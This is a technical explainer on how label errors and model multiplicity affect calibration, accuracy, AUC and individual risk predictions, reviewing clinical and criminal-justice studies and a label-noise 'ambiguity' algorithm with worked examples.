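A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk should have the outcome. Checking calibration would reveal a model that halved everyone's risk, but two perfectly calibrated models can still give the same person very different risks.

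Suppose a clinic has seen 400 women, 100 in each of four groups. One model uses only age and the other only blood pressure:

| Group | Women who develop the condition | Risk from age model | Risk from blood-pressure model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, high blood pressure | 50 of 100 | 30% | 30% |
| Older, normal blood pressure | 10 of 100 | 30% | 6% |
| Younger, high blood pressure | 10 of 100 | 6% | 30% |
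| Younger, normal blood pressure | 2 of 100 | 6% | 6% |

Of the 200 older women, 60 (30%) develop the condition, and of the 200 younger women, 12 (6%) do. The age model predicts these same risks, so it is perfectly calibrated, and the same calculation shows that the blood pressure model is too. Both models have an AUC of 0.70, and if the clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, both are 62% accurate. But they give different predictions for half of the women. An older woman with normal blood pressure has a predicted risk of 30% from the age model and 6% from the blood pressure model.

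A model that used both features would give her a risk of 10%, the rate in her group. Adding a third feature would split the group again and might change her predicted risk. For this reason, *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has a single true individual risk, only the rate among people who share the features a particular model uses.

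One way to measure such conflicts is to count the people whose predicted risk could change by at least a chosen amount if the developer switched to a competing model (*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, 2022). The right amount depends on the decision, since a 5-point change may matter in one clinic but not another.

### When the test labels are wrong too

The examples so far assume that the developer knows the true answers. Suppose instead that 10% of the test labels are flipped at random. By the earlier formula, a model with a true accuracy of 95% disagrees with 10% + 80% × 5% = 14% of the labels and so scores 86%, while a perfect model scores 90%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the better model still scores higher on average.

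This fails when the chance of a flip depends on the case. Take 1,000 test cases with 100 wrong labels and a model that is truly wrong about 50 cases. Its score depends on where the wrong labels fall:

| Where the 100 wrong labels fall | Wrong predictions that look right | Right predictions that look wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on cases the model gets right | 0 | 100 | 85% |
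| At random | 5 | 95 | 86% |
| On all 50 of the model's errors and 50 other cases | 50 | 50 | 95% |

In the last row, the measured accuracy happens to equal the true accuracy, but every prediction counted as wrong is actually correct, and all 50 real errors are counted as correct. A model that had learned all of the labelers' mistakes would score 100% on this test with a true accuracy of 90%, while a perfect model would score 90%.

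Wrong predictions can match wrong labels because people and models find the same cases hard, or because the same process produced the training and test labels. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes an experiment with the same systematic errors in both sets. Accuracy on the validation data stayed high even when 25% of the labels were wrong, but the models' true performance had fallen.

Doubtful labels and model errors do not always overlap enough to matter much. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares the test labels for a model called Laya with those of an independent labeler, and the two sets disagreed on about 3.5% of the cases. Laya's error rate was higher on the 37 disputed cases (39.9%, against 12.2% on the rest), but those cases accounted for only 11% of its errors. Counting a prediction as right if it matched either label would have raised accuracy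 from 86.9% to 88.0%.

Wrong test labels also distort comparisons between models less than they distort each model's score. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether language models can write code that meets set limits on time and memory, points out that a wrong label lowers every model's score, so most of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Label errors of 16% left differences of around one percentage point between models. Less of the effect cancels if only some models have learned the errors, or if noise affects one class much more than the other, as in the hospital experiments where noisy labels favored the worse model.

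The same problem arises with numeric labels. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports a benchmark in which 15% of the records were wrong. Cleaning the training data reduced a model's average error by 22% when measured against correct test values, but the reduction appeared to be 16% when measured against uncleaned test records. The uncleaned records also made the errors look nearly twice as large as they were, both for the model trained on cleaned data and for the one trained on uncleaned data.

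For AUC, the effect of wrong labels has a simple formula if flips depend only on a person's true class. Rewriting a result in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) in terms of posterior noise rates gives:

measured AUC − 0.5 = [1 − q(positive label) − q(negative label)] × (true AUC − 0.5)

The factor in square brackets is 0.80 with the Coombe Hospital's rates of 18.5% and 1.7%. A model with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of 0.74, and a perfect model would have one of 0.90.

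Label errors lower the measured AUC much more when the condition is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill and 10% of all labels are flipped at random. The data then contain 180 positive labels, 90 of them wrong, and 820 negative labels, 10 of them wrong. The factor falls to 0.49, so a perfect model has a measured AUC of only 0.74, although its measured accuracy is still 90%.

However, the AUC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for every model, so their ranking does not change. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with first showing that the model with the best AUC on such labels also has the best AUC on clean ones. AUC is therefore a safer guide than accuracy for choosing between models when a hospital misses many cases, as long as it misses mild and obvious cases equally often.

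Calibration against noisy labels measures how well predictions match the records. If recording errors at the Coombe Hospital depended only on whether a woman had diabetes, women with a true risk of 50% would have a recorded rate of 44%, and women with a true risk of 2% would have a recorded rate of 4%. A model that predicted 44% and 4% for these groups would look perfectly calibrated, even though its prediction for the second group would be twice the true risk. No calibration plot based on the same records would show this error.

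### Ovarian tumors: 59,400 models and 100 patients

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much individual predictions can vary while population measures stay stable. Their models estimated the chance that an ovarian tumor was malignant from six facts, including the patient's age, the tumor's size and a blood test. They applied every model to the same 100 real patients from Leuven, Belgium, whom they had set aside for this purpose. The main training data were synthetic records that imitated real ones, so the researchers could draw samples of any size.

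First they trained 100 models with the same method, each on a different random sample of patients. Then they also varied the type of model, the method of measuring the tumor, the handling of missing blood tests and the hospital that supplied the patients. With 100 random samples for each of the 594 combinations, they trained 59,400 models for each sample size.

For each patient, they took the range that held the middle 95% of the predicted risks. They also checked whether each prediction was above or below 10%, because doctors commonly use that cut-off to recommend specialist surgery. The last column of the table shows the share of models whose prediction fell on the opposite side of the cut-off from the majority, averaged over the patients.

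| What varied | Training patients | Average AUC | Average range for a patient | Widest range for a patient | Models in the minority at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 22 points | 65 points | 6% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 | 4 points | 14 points | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 0.92 | 46 points | 91 points | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.93 | 39 points | 98 points | 11% |

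The average AUC and the average calibration index barely changed. Larger samples nearly removed the variation due to sampling but had little effect on the remaining variation. With 10,000 patients, a patient's estimated risk still varied across a range of 18 points on average when only the modeling method changed.

The averages make the models look more alike than they were. When everything varied, the AUC of individual models trained on 10,000 patients ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so a developer could have rejected some. One method of filling in missing blood test results used the patient's diagnosis, which a doctor would not yet have, and this may explain some of the highest AUCs. The hospitals also treated different mixes of patients. About half of the tumors in the Rome data were malignant, compared with 23% in the Malmö data, so models trained on them would give different risks.

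The first row of the table therefore has the clearest evidence. Those 100 models used the same method and population, and their AUCs all lay between 0.89 and 0.93, but the predicted risk varied by 22 points for a typical patient and by 65 points for one patient.

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can improve care for patients as a whole even if its risk estimates for individuals are unreliable. They do not conclude that doctors should stop using such models, but they argue that doctors should discuss this uncertainty with patients.

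### Medical images: changing only the random seed

The models in the ovarian study differed in many ways, but very small differences in training can also change a diagnosis. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) used five collections of medical images and four types of neural network. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 networks on the same images and labels, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the last layer.

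Lockfisch and colleagues call an image unstable if the 50 networks do not all give it the same diagnosis. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one type of network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. This is a strict standard, because one differing diagnosis out of 50 makes an image unstable. Two networks picked at random from the breast ultrasound group disagreed on only 11% of the images.

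The networks also varied in accuracy, by up to 16 percentage points in one breast ultrasound group. But that collection's test set had only 156 images, too few to show that the differences were real. By the paper's main test, only two of the 1,000 networks were clearly worse than the best in their group.

That test can miss real differences because it compares overall error rates and ignores which images each network got wrong. A second test, which compared networks image by image, distinguished many more of them. For one type of network on abdominal scans, it found that only 12% of the others were indistinguishable from the best. So some of the "equally valid" models are probably not equally good, but a hospital with a small test set could not detect the difference.

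On the chest X-rays, by contrast, two networks of the same type disagreed on less than 3% of their answers, although even the best of the 50 got 16% wrong. They must therefore have shared most of their errors. Lockfisch and colleagues attribute this to systematic bias and warn against treating agreement as a sign of correctness.

Wrong training labels are one possible cause. The X-rays came from CheXpert, the collection in which two radiologists each disagreed with about half of the labels they reviewed. Fifty networks trained on the same wrong labels may all learn the same mistakes, and changing the seed would not reveal them.

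### Pre-eclampsia: stable calibration at 456 patients

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, asked how many patients a developer needs. Their example was a model that predicts complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. They treated the risks given by a formula from earlier research as the true risks. They drew a sample of women, generated each woman's outcome at random from her true risk, and trained a model on these data. They repeated this 1,000 times for each method and sample size.

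A standard calculation gives 456 women as the minimum recommended sample for developing this model. With samples of that size, almost all the models produced by lasso regression, a common method, had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.75. When Riley and colleagues plotted predicted against actual risk for many of these models, the curves lay fairly close together. But some women's predicted risks ranged from about 0 to about 1, depending on which sample was used to develop the model.

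Such women were rare. The average width of a woman's 95% interval was 24 percentage points, and for nearly all women it was below about 43. Calibration was also less stable than the curves suggest. Riley and colleagues measured it by a slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The slope had a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.33, and only about half of the models had a slope within 0.1 of 1. But a developer has only one sample, and would see one acceptable curve with no sign of which women's predictions depended on that sample.

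More flexible methods did worse. With 456 women, gradient boosting gave an average interval of 88 points. In this case the population measures did show a problem, with an average AUC of 0.67 and an average calibration slope of 0.22.

### When similar models mostly agree

The disagreement limit of twice the error rate is a worst case, and real models often come nowhere near it. To measure how close they come, researchers can use self-consistency, which Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define as the probability that two models from the same training process give a person the same prediction. If B models assess a person, and B₁ of them predict "yes" and B₀ predict "no", the estimate is:

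self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

If seven of ten models predict "yes", 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so self-consistency is 53%. It is 100% when all the models agree and close to 50% when they split evenly.

The formula for self-consistency does not use the true label, so wrong test labels cannot distort the result. But self-consistency measures only whether models agree, and they can all agree on a wrong answer.

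Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the COMPAS data. For about half of the people tested, self-consistency was below 70%, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 50%, so the models split almost evenly between "will reoffend" and "will not".

Singh and Castillo found much milder disagreement in their study of prison releases in Catalonia. They extended self-consistency to any set of models and worked out how low its average could be. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given average error rate, the total number of disagreements is largest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. With two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, average agreement can be as low as 80%, the same limit as before. With many such models,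 it cannot fall below 82%.

They then searched for simple scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and found 78. The rules gave quite different weights to the same facts about a prisoner. Pairs of rules agreed on 91% of people on average, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. In the worst case, pairs of models would agree on an average of only 54% of people, if all 78 had an error rate of about 35%, roughly that of the rules from which the search began. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

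Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped. They allowed only rules in which worse indicators never lower the risk score and kept only those that treated groups about equally, so fewer models qualified than in studies that consider only accuracy.

These results are compatible with those of Marx and colleagues, who looked for the competing model that would change the most predictions. Singh and Castillo measured agreement among the models their search found, and they note that other equally good models might change a given person's prediction. Their figures also come from one prison system and one simple type of model. Still, they are good evidence that having many equally accurate models does not by itself make most predictions arbitrary.

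Here too, the models agreed often but were not very accurate. They were wrong about a third of the time and disagreed only 9% of the time, so they must have shared most of their errors.

### What these studies can tell us about label noise

None of these studies altered training labels to imitate recording errors:

| Study | What differed between models |
|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | The choice among nearly equally accurate linear models |
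| Barreñada and colleagues | The sample of patients, the modeling method, the measurements, the handling of missing data and the hospital |
| Lockfisch and colleagues | The random seed |
| Riley and colleagues | The sample of patients, with newly generated outcomes |
| Cooper and colleagues | The resampled training data |
| Singh and Castillo | The search for models, including its random seeds |

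These studies found that models with similar population measures can give the same person different predictions. This holds whatever makes the models differ, including label errors, but the effect sizes cannot be used to estimate the effect of label errors. The 39-point average range in the ovarian study does not measure how far wrong diagnoses in the training data would move a patient's predicted risk. All 78 models in Catalonia learned from the same labels, so their 91% agreement is poor evidence that wrong labels would do little harm.

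Resampling patients, as Cooper and colleagues did and as bootstrap instability plots do, captures part of the effect of wrong labels. Each new sample includes some wrong labels and leaves out others, which partly explains why the predictions vary. But this variation is mixed with the ordinary variation from having different patients and, like label-draw variance, does not reveal the systematic error that missed cases cause.

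To isolate the effect of label errors, researchers must keep the patients, method and seed fixed and change only the labels, as Meyer and colleagues did for worst-case errors.

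## Can retraining on plausible corrected labels show who is at risk?

Nagaraj and colleagues also keep the patients and the method fixed and change only the labels. Instead of looking for the worst case, they draw label errors at random, at the rates they believe apply, and see how the model responds. Their Algorithm 1 has five steps:

1. For each case, decide at random whether the recorded label is wrong, using its posterior noise rate as the probability.
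2. Count the labels drawn as wrong. If the number is too far from the expected one, discard the draw and go back to step 1.
3. Reverse those labels. This gives a corrected dataset that could be the true one.
4. Train a new model on the corrected dataset.
5. Repeat until there are enough models.

A person's ambiguity is the share of these models whose prediction for that person differs from the person's label in the model's own corrected training data. It combines uncertainty about the person's true label with uncertainty about which model the true labels would have produced.

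The procedure does not search for the real noise draw. The 910 patients with negative labels in the earlier example allow about 10²³ possible draws, so the procedure will almost never produce the real one, and nobody would recognise it if it did.

### Six patients and four draws

Suppose a hospital misses a quarter of its ill patients and never records a healthy patient as ill. Six patients, A to F, have blood test values from 1 to 6, and the hospital has recorded C, D and F as ill. We would then expect four of the six to be ill, so each of the three negative labels has a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

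The model predicts "ill" for values at or above a cut-off of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and training picks the cut-off that contradicts the fewest labels. With the recorded labels, this is 3. Suppose the first four draws that pass step 2 reverse the labels of E, A, B and E again. The table shows whether each new model's prediction agrees with the corrected label:

| Patient (test value) | Recorded label | Draw 1: E ill | Draw 2: A ill | Draw 3: B ill | Draw 4: E ill | Ambiguity |
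|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | Healthy | Agrees | Differs | Agrees | Agrees | 25% |
| B (2) | Healthy | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 0% |
| C (3) | Ill | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 0% |
| D (4) | Ill | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 0% |
| E (5) | Healthy | Agrees | Differs | Differs | Agrees | 50% |
| F (6) | Ill | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 0% |
| Cut-off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | |

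E has the highest ambiguity. All four models predict that E is ill, because C and D are ill and have lower test values, but E's corrected label is "healthy" in two of the draws. With many more draws, A's ambiguity would approach 33% and E's 67%, while everyone else's would stay at zero.

### Which draws count as plausible?

The tolerance ε in step 2 sets how far the share of reversed labels may be from the posterior noise rate, as a percentage of that rate. The default is 10%. With 1,000 negative labels and a posterior noise rate of 20%, the expected number of errors is 200, and the procedure keeps draws with 181 to 219 reversed labels.

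Random draws give an unbiased estimate even with few models, although Nagaraj and colleagues worry that an unusual draw could bias it. Unusual draws only make the estimate less precise. Discarding them improves precision but may exclude the kind of draw that really happened.

Their Proposition 9 gives a tolerance wide enough to include the real draw with a chosen probability. If n cases share the noise rate q, and δ is the acceptable chance of excluding the real draw, the tolerance must be at least:

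ε = √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)] / q

With 10,000 cases, 20% noise and 90% confidence, the square root is 0.0122, and dividing it by 0.2 gives about 6%. The published formula adds a term for any gap between the noise rate and the posterior noise rate. That term is zero here. It is also unnecessary in general, because errors among cases with the same recorded label occur at the posterior rate.

The formula gives a larger tolerance than necessary in this example, where 3.3% would be enough. But the default of 10% is much too narrow when errors are rare. With 910 negative labels and 10 expected errors, it keeps only draws with exactly 10 errors. If each label is wrong at random, the real number is exactly 10 only about one time in eight. The tolerance would have to be just over 50% to include the real draw 90% of the time.

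### Does higher ambiguity mean higher risk?

According to Proposition 5, if a model is right about a person more often than not, a higher noise rate for that person's label means higher ambiguity. Let e be the chance that a retrained model is wrong about the person, and s the chance that the corrected label is wrong. The prediction and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If the two errors are independent, then:

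ambiguity = e(1 − s) + s(1 − e) = e + (1 − 2e)s

When e is below one half, this rises with s. The proof then takes it as "intuitively true" that s rises with the noise rate. The corrected label is wrong if the record was right and the draw reversed it, or if the record was wrong and the draw left it alone. Each case has probability q(1 − q), so s = 2q(1 − q). This rises until q reaches one half and then falls, so the proof's step holds only for labels that are probably right. For the breathless Covid patient whose negative test had a 76.5% chance of being wrong, s is 36%, lower than the 42% for someone whose q is 30%.

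A larger problem is that e also differs between people. Under class-level noise, everyone with the same recorded label has the same q, so any ranking among them must come from the models' predictions. Let d be the share of retrained models that contradict the *recorded* label. If the models' predictions for a person do not depend on that person's own drawn label, then:

ambiguity = q + (1 − 2q)d

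Suppose half of all patients are ill and the hospital misses 40% of them, as in the 2025 clinical study. The possible values are:

| Recorded label | Retrained models predict | Chance that the label is wrong | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | All "healthy" | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Healthy | Half "ill" | 28.6% | 50% |
| Healthy | All "ill" | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Ill | All "ill" | 0% | 0% |
| Ill | All "healthy" | 0% | 100% |

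The patient in the last row has the highest possible ambiguity but no chance of regret, because the label is certainly right and anyone comparing it with the prediction can see that the model is wrong. Ambiguity measures the chance of a mistake, including mistakes that are plain to see, although Nagaraj and colleagues call it a viable measure of regret.

Even as a measure of mistakes, ambiguity can be far off, because a class-level noise rate ignores what a patient's features reveal about the label. Suppose two patients have negative labels and every model predicts "ill" for both. Both then have an ambiguity of 71.4%. If the first patient's features imply a 90% risk, the label is wrong with probability 78%, so the prediction is wrong with probability 22%. If the second patient's features imply a 60% risk, the prediction is wrong with probability 62.5%. The first patient's high ambiguity is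 a sign that the label is doubtful, not the prediction.

### Models that fit every label

Patient B's label is as doubtful as A's or E's, but B's ambiguity is zero. When a draw reverses B's label, retraining moves the cut-off to fit the new label, so the model's prediction for B always matches B's label.

A model flexible enough to fit every label reproduces each corrected dataset perfectly, so everyone's ambiguity is zero whatever the noise rate. The argument for Proposition 5 fails because the model's errors are not independent of the drawn labels. This matters for neural networks trained for a long time, which can repeat nearly all the wrong labels in their training data. Nagaraj and colleagues demonstrate ambiguity only with logistic regression, which is much less able to memorise individual labels.

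Developers can avoid the problem by splitting each corrected dataset into parts and comparing each person's label with the prediction of a model trained on the parts that don't include that person, so the label doesn't influence the prediction.

### The right number of corrections, on the wrong patients

If a draw treats all negative labels alike, the corrected dataset will have about the right number of ill patients, but it will often label the wrong patients as ill. In the earlier example, 100 patients have identical features and a 70% risk, and the hospital misses 40% of ill patients. Of the 58 negative labels, 28 are wrong.

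Suppose 10% of all the hospital's patients are ill. The posterior noise rate for negative labels across the hospital is then 4.3%, so a typical draw reverses two or three of the 58 labels instead of 28. The group then has about 45 positive labels, and nearly every retrained model predicts "healthy" for all 100 patients. The 58 patients with negative labels have an ambiguity of about 4%, although the prediction is wrong for almost half of them.

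If half of the hospital's patients were ill instead, a typical draw would reverse 17 of the 58 labels, and the models would correctly favor "ill". In general, such draws pull everyone's apparent risk towards the hospital's overall rate. The models' cut-off stays at a true risk of 50% when half of the patients are ill, but it is 80% when only 10% are, hardly better than the 83% without correction. The classes in the clinical study were about equal in size, so its results could not reveal this flaw.

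Algorithm 1 also allows a separate noise rate for each case, which would solve the problem, but that rate depends on the patient's unknown true risk. One possible compromise is to first estimate the risk with noise-corrected training, then base the draws on that estimate.

### Where do the noise rates come from?

Nagaraj and colleagues assume that the noise model is correct and that developers know what share of people truly belong to each class. The second assumption is easier to meet, because the share of ill patients follows from the noise rates and the recorded share:

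true share = (recorded share − p₀) / (1 − p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ is the chance that an ill patient gets the wrong label, and p₀ is the chance that a healthy patient does. At the Coombe Hospital, 11.0% of the women have a recorded diagnosis, p₁ is 14.3% and p₀ is 2.3%, so the share who are actually ill is 10.5%.

The true share of positive cases matters even if every label is equally likely to be wrong, although Nagaraj and colleagues' table of noise models lists uniform noise as not requiring this information. In the earlier example with 100 ill people among 1,000 and 10% of all labels wrong, half of the 180 positive labels were wrong but only 1.2% of the 820 negative ones. Reversing 10% of each group would give a "corrected" dataset with 244 ill patients, further from the true 100 than the 180 in the original data.

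Noise rates are much harder to find. *Dual T* (2020) notes that noisy data cannot determine them without some knowledge of the true labels. If 9% of patients have a positive label, 10% may be ill and the hospital misses one in ten of them, or 15% may be ill and it misses four in ten.

The usual solution relies on anchor points, which are cases whose features leave no doubt about the true class. If a combination of symptoms always means illness, and 40% of patients with those symptoms have a negative label, the hospital misses 40% of ill patients. Developers rarely know which cases these are, so they train a model on the noisy labels and treat the case with the highest predicted chance of a positive label as an anchor point.

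This method fails when there are no anchor points, as *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) points out. If no patient's risk is above 70% and the hospital misses 40% of the ill, the highest chance of a positive label is 42%, and the method would estimate that the hospital misses 58%. The method is therefore a poor choice for predicting gestational diabetes at twelve weeks, when no woman's features make the outcome certain. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest checking the noise model against estimated rates and cite *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021), which proposes a method that doesn't need anchor points.

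Relying on a single case is also risky, because one bad probability estimate can spoil the result. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) use a group of cases instead. In one version, they train a model on half of the data to rank cases by how likely they are to have a given label. They then count how often each label occurs among the top-ranked cases in the other half. A smaller group is purer but gives a less precise estimate of these frequencies.

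In tests on letters and handwritten digits, the group method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off. But if the top-ranked patients have a risk of only 70%, the group method, like the anchor-point method, will overestimate the share of missed cases. De Juan and colleagues also warn that it may work poorly when one class is rare, as most diseases are.

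*Beyond Images* (2022) describes a method that estimates noise rates from the pattern of disagreement among the recorded labels of similar cases. If a case and its two nearest neighbors always have the same true label, any disagreement must come from errors. This works better for clear photographs than for patients. Two patients who each have a 70% risk will have different outcomes 42% of the time, even if every label is correct. If it assumed symmetric noise, the method would estimate a noise rate of 30% from that disagreement.

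Another approach fits a statistical model that treats the true outcome as an unobserved variable. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), which describes two software packages for fitting such models, warns of "label switching", where a solution with the two classes swapped fits the data equally well. The assumption that noise rates are below one half, which Nagaraj and colleagues also make, rules out label switching.

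The most direct way to estimate the posterior noise rates is to recheck some labels. If experts recheck 400 randomly chosen negative labels and find 4 errors, the estimated rate for negative labels is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 2.5%. Rechecking positive labels in the same way gives the other rate, and Algorithm 1 then needs no separate estimate of the class shares. The labels must be chosen at random, because rechecking only suspicious records would make errors look more common than they are.

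### What if the noise rates are wrong?

Suppose half of 1,000 patients are ill and the hospital misses 40% of them but believes it misses 20%. Its file has 700 negative labels, 200 of them wrong. The hospital would calculate from its mistaken rate that 375 patients are ill and 75 of the negative labels are wrong. Most draws would then reverse between 60 and 90 labels.

Nagaraj and colleagues suggest allowing for such mistakes by widening the tolerance. This would not help, because the tolerance only determines which draws to discard. The draws would still cluster around 75 errors, and one with 200 would practically never occur. They also suggest assuming a higher noise rate. This would at least produce draws with more errors, but the hospital would have to guess how high to set the rate.

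Researchers can test how much such mistakes matter by deliberately giving a method the wrong noise rates. *Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses for Learning with Label Noise?* (2022) did this for two forms of noise-corrected training and found that encouraging losses to vary more between cases, instead of penalising variation, made both more robust. Nagaraj and colleagues report no such test for ambiguity.

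### Epidemiologists' version of the same idea

Epidemiologists have long drawn plausible true labels to correct their estimates of how strongly a disease is linked to, say, a chemical exposure. Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* explains the procedure, citing a 2003 article by Lash and Fink for the step that reclassifies individual records:

1. Choose a range of plausible values for the test's sensitivity (1 − p₁) and specificity (1 − p₀), and draw one value of each.
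2. Use them to calculate how likely each recorded label is to be right.
3. Reclassify each record at random with the resulting probabilities.
4. Estimate the link between exposure and disease from the reclassified data.
5. Repeat many times and report the range of estimates.

The main difference from Algorithm 1 is that the first step draws new noise rates each time. In the last example, a hospital that thought it missed between 20% and 50% of ill patients would get draws with about 75 to 300 errors, a range that includes the real 200. The result still depends on the chosen range, and Columbia Public Health notes that researchers have not agreed on how best to choose it. Fox, Maclehose and Lash (2023) provide software for such analyses in *SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias analysis* because epidemiologists rarely carry them out.

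Multiple imputation, a standard method for filling in missing data, uses a similar idea. Researchers check the true labels of some participants and treat everyone else's as missing. They use the checked group to estimate how the true label depends on the recorded label and the person's features. They then draw true labels for the others many times, analyse each completed dataset and average the results. Because the draws use features, they avoid correcting a realistic number of labels but choosing the wrong participants to correct.

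Drawing labels repeatedly also works better than assigning each person a single label. *Development of the multivariate administrative data cystectomy model* describes a model that estimates each hospital patient's probability of having had a particular type of bladder removal. Turning each probability into a single yes or no made the operation look nearly seven times as common as it was. When the researchers drew each patient's status repeatedly from that probability, every estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval of the true value.

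The participants who are checked must be representative of those who are not. *Combining self-reported and objectively measured survey data to improve hypertension prevalence estimates* used multiple imputation to correct data from a Portuguese health survey. The correction is valid only if people with hypertension and similar people without it were equally likely to have their blood pressure measured, a condition the researchers could not verify.

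Many studies have no checked participants, so *Flexibly Accounting for Exposure Misclassification With External Validation Data* (Edwards, Cole and Fox, 2020) adapts imputation to use checks from another population. A hospital that borrows figures this way should borrow p₁ and p₀ but calculate its own posterior noise rates, because those depend on how common the disease is among its patients.

Epidemiologists use these draws to estimate averages, so it doesn't matter that each draw corrects the wrong people's labels. The drawn labels add no new information about an individual. If a woman's label has a 1.7% chance of being wrong, about 1.7% of the draws will reverse it. Only retraining adds information about her, by showing how the model's prediction for her changes with errors in everyone's labels.

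### How many models are enough?

With 100 models, a person's estimated ambiguity has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to separate A from E in the six-patient example, but not to measure small risks. When negative labels have a 1.1% chance of being wrong, a third of patients with a negative label would keep it in all 100 draws. Their ambiguity would look lower than other people's purely by chance.

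Developers can remove this source of luck by not drawing the person's own label. They can instead estimate d from models that were not trained on that person and then use the formula q + (1 − 2q)d. This still requires retraining the model many times. Training a hundred logistic regressions takes little compute for most hospital datasets, but training a hundred large neural networks takes a hundred times as much compute as training one.

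### New patients and disagreement

Calculating ambiguity requires a recorded label. Nagaraj and colleagues used ambiguity to decide which predictions to withhold in a test with intensive-care patients, relying on noisy labels for those patients. A hospital would not have such a label for a new patient. In their DNA experiments, they instead used disagreement, which needs no label. It is the share of retrained models whose prediction differs from that of the model in use.

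In the six-patient example, the model in use has a cut-off of 3, and one of the four retrained models has a cut-off of 2. Disagreement is therefore 25% for a new patient with a test value of 2 and zero for one with a value of 5. Among the original patients, B has a value of 2 and an ambiguity of zero, and E has a value of 5 and an ambiguity of 50%. There is more reason to doubt E's label, but of the two, only B's prediction depends on which labels are wrong.

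Unlike label-draw variance, disagreement can reveal a systematic error. In the earlier group of 2,500 similar people with a true risk of 55%, an uncorrected model predicts "no" because the hospital misses a fifth of ill patients, which makes 19.6% of the group's negative labels wrong. If the draws use that rate, the corrected datasets have about 55% positive labels, practically every retrained model predicts "yes", and disagreement is close to 100%. But if only 10% of the hospital's patients are ill and the draws use the overall rate for negative labels, 2.2%, the retrained models also predict "no" and disagreement is close to zero.

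A prediction can also have low disagreement and a high chance of being wrong. If the hospital had used noise-corrected training and drawn errors at the group's own rate, the model in use and the retrained models would nearly all predict "yes" for these 2,500 people. Disagreement would be close to zero, but the prediction would be wrong for 45% of them.

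## What do other measures of individual reliability tell us?

Ambiguity and disagreement require noise rates, which many developers don't know. Researchers have other ways to judge how far to trust one person's prediction. They designed most of them for small samples or deliberate tampering, not for recording errors, so the measures differ in how they treat wrong labels:

| Measure | What varies | What stays fixed | What it guarantees | Wrong labels |
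|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap instability | Which patients are in the training data | Each patient's features and label, and the training method | Nothing, as it is an estimate | Copied into every new dataset |
| Effective sample size | The outcomes, or which patients are in the data | The training method | Nothing, as it is an estimate | Treated as correct |
| Conformal prediction | The calibration cases and the new person | The trained model | The right answer is in the set at a chosen rate, on average | Can push the true rate up or down |
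| Label-flip certificate | Any labels, up to a stated number | All features and the training method | The prediction stays the same | Covered, up to that number |

### Rebuilding the model on resampled patients

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, argue that developers should check how stable a model's predictions are for subgroups and for individuals, not just overall. Their method uses the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate drawing a new sample:

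1. Pick patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next pick, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Repeat every step of building the model on the new dataset, including the choice of features.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
4. Do this hundreds of times, and plot each patient's range of predicted risks.

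A patient's classification instability is the share of rebuilt models that put the patient on the other side of the cut-off from the original model. It is calculated like disagreement, but the models differ because the patients were resampled, not because the labels were corrected.

Ruiz, Mateu-Estivill and colleagues (2026), in *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly*, used this method on a very small dataset of patients with acromegaly, a disorder in which a tumor usually makes the body produce too much growth hormone. They wanted to predict from brain scans which patients would respond to the usual drugs. Of the 49 patients with suitable scans and results, 26 had responded. A logistic regression on three automatically chosen image features classified 33 of the 49 correctly.

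They then rebuilt this model 1,000 times. On average, a patient's predicted probability differed from the original by 18 percentage points, and 26.3% of the rebuilt models classified the patient differently. For 6 of the 49 patients, most of the rebuilt models gave the opposite class. One reason is that the rebuilt models often used different features. The feature that had looked most dependable was chosen in 49 of 50 cross-validation rounds, but it appeared in only about half of the rebuilt models.

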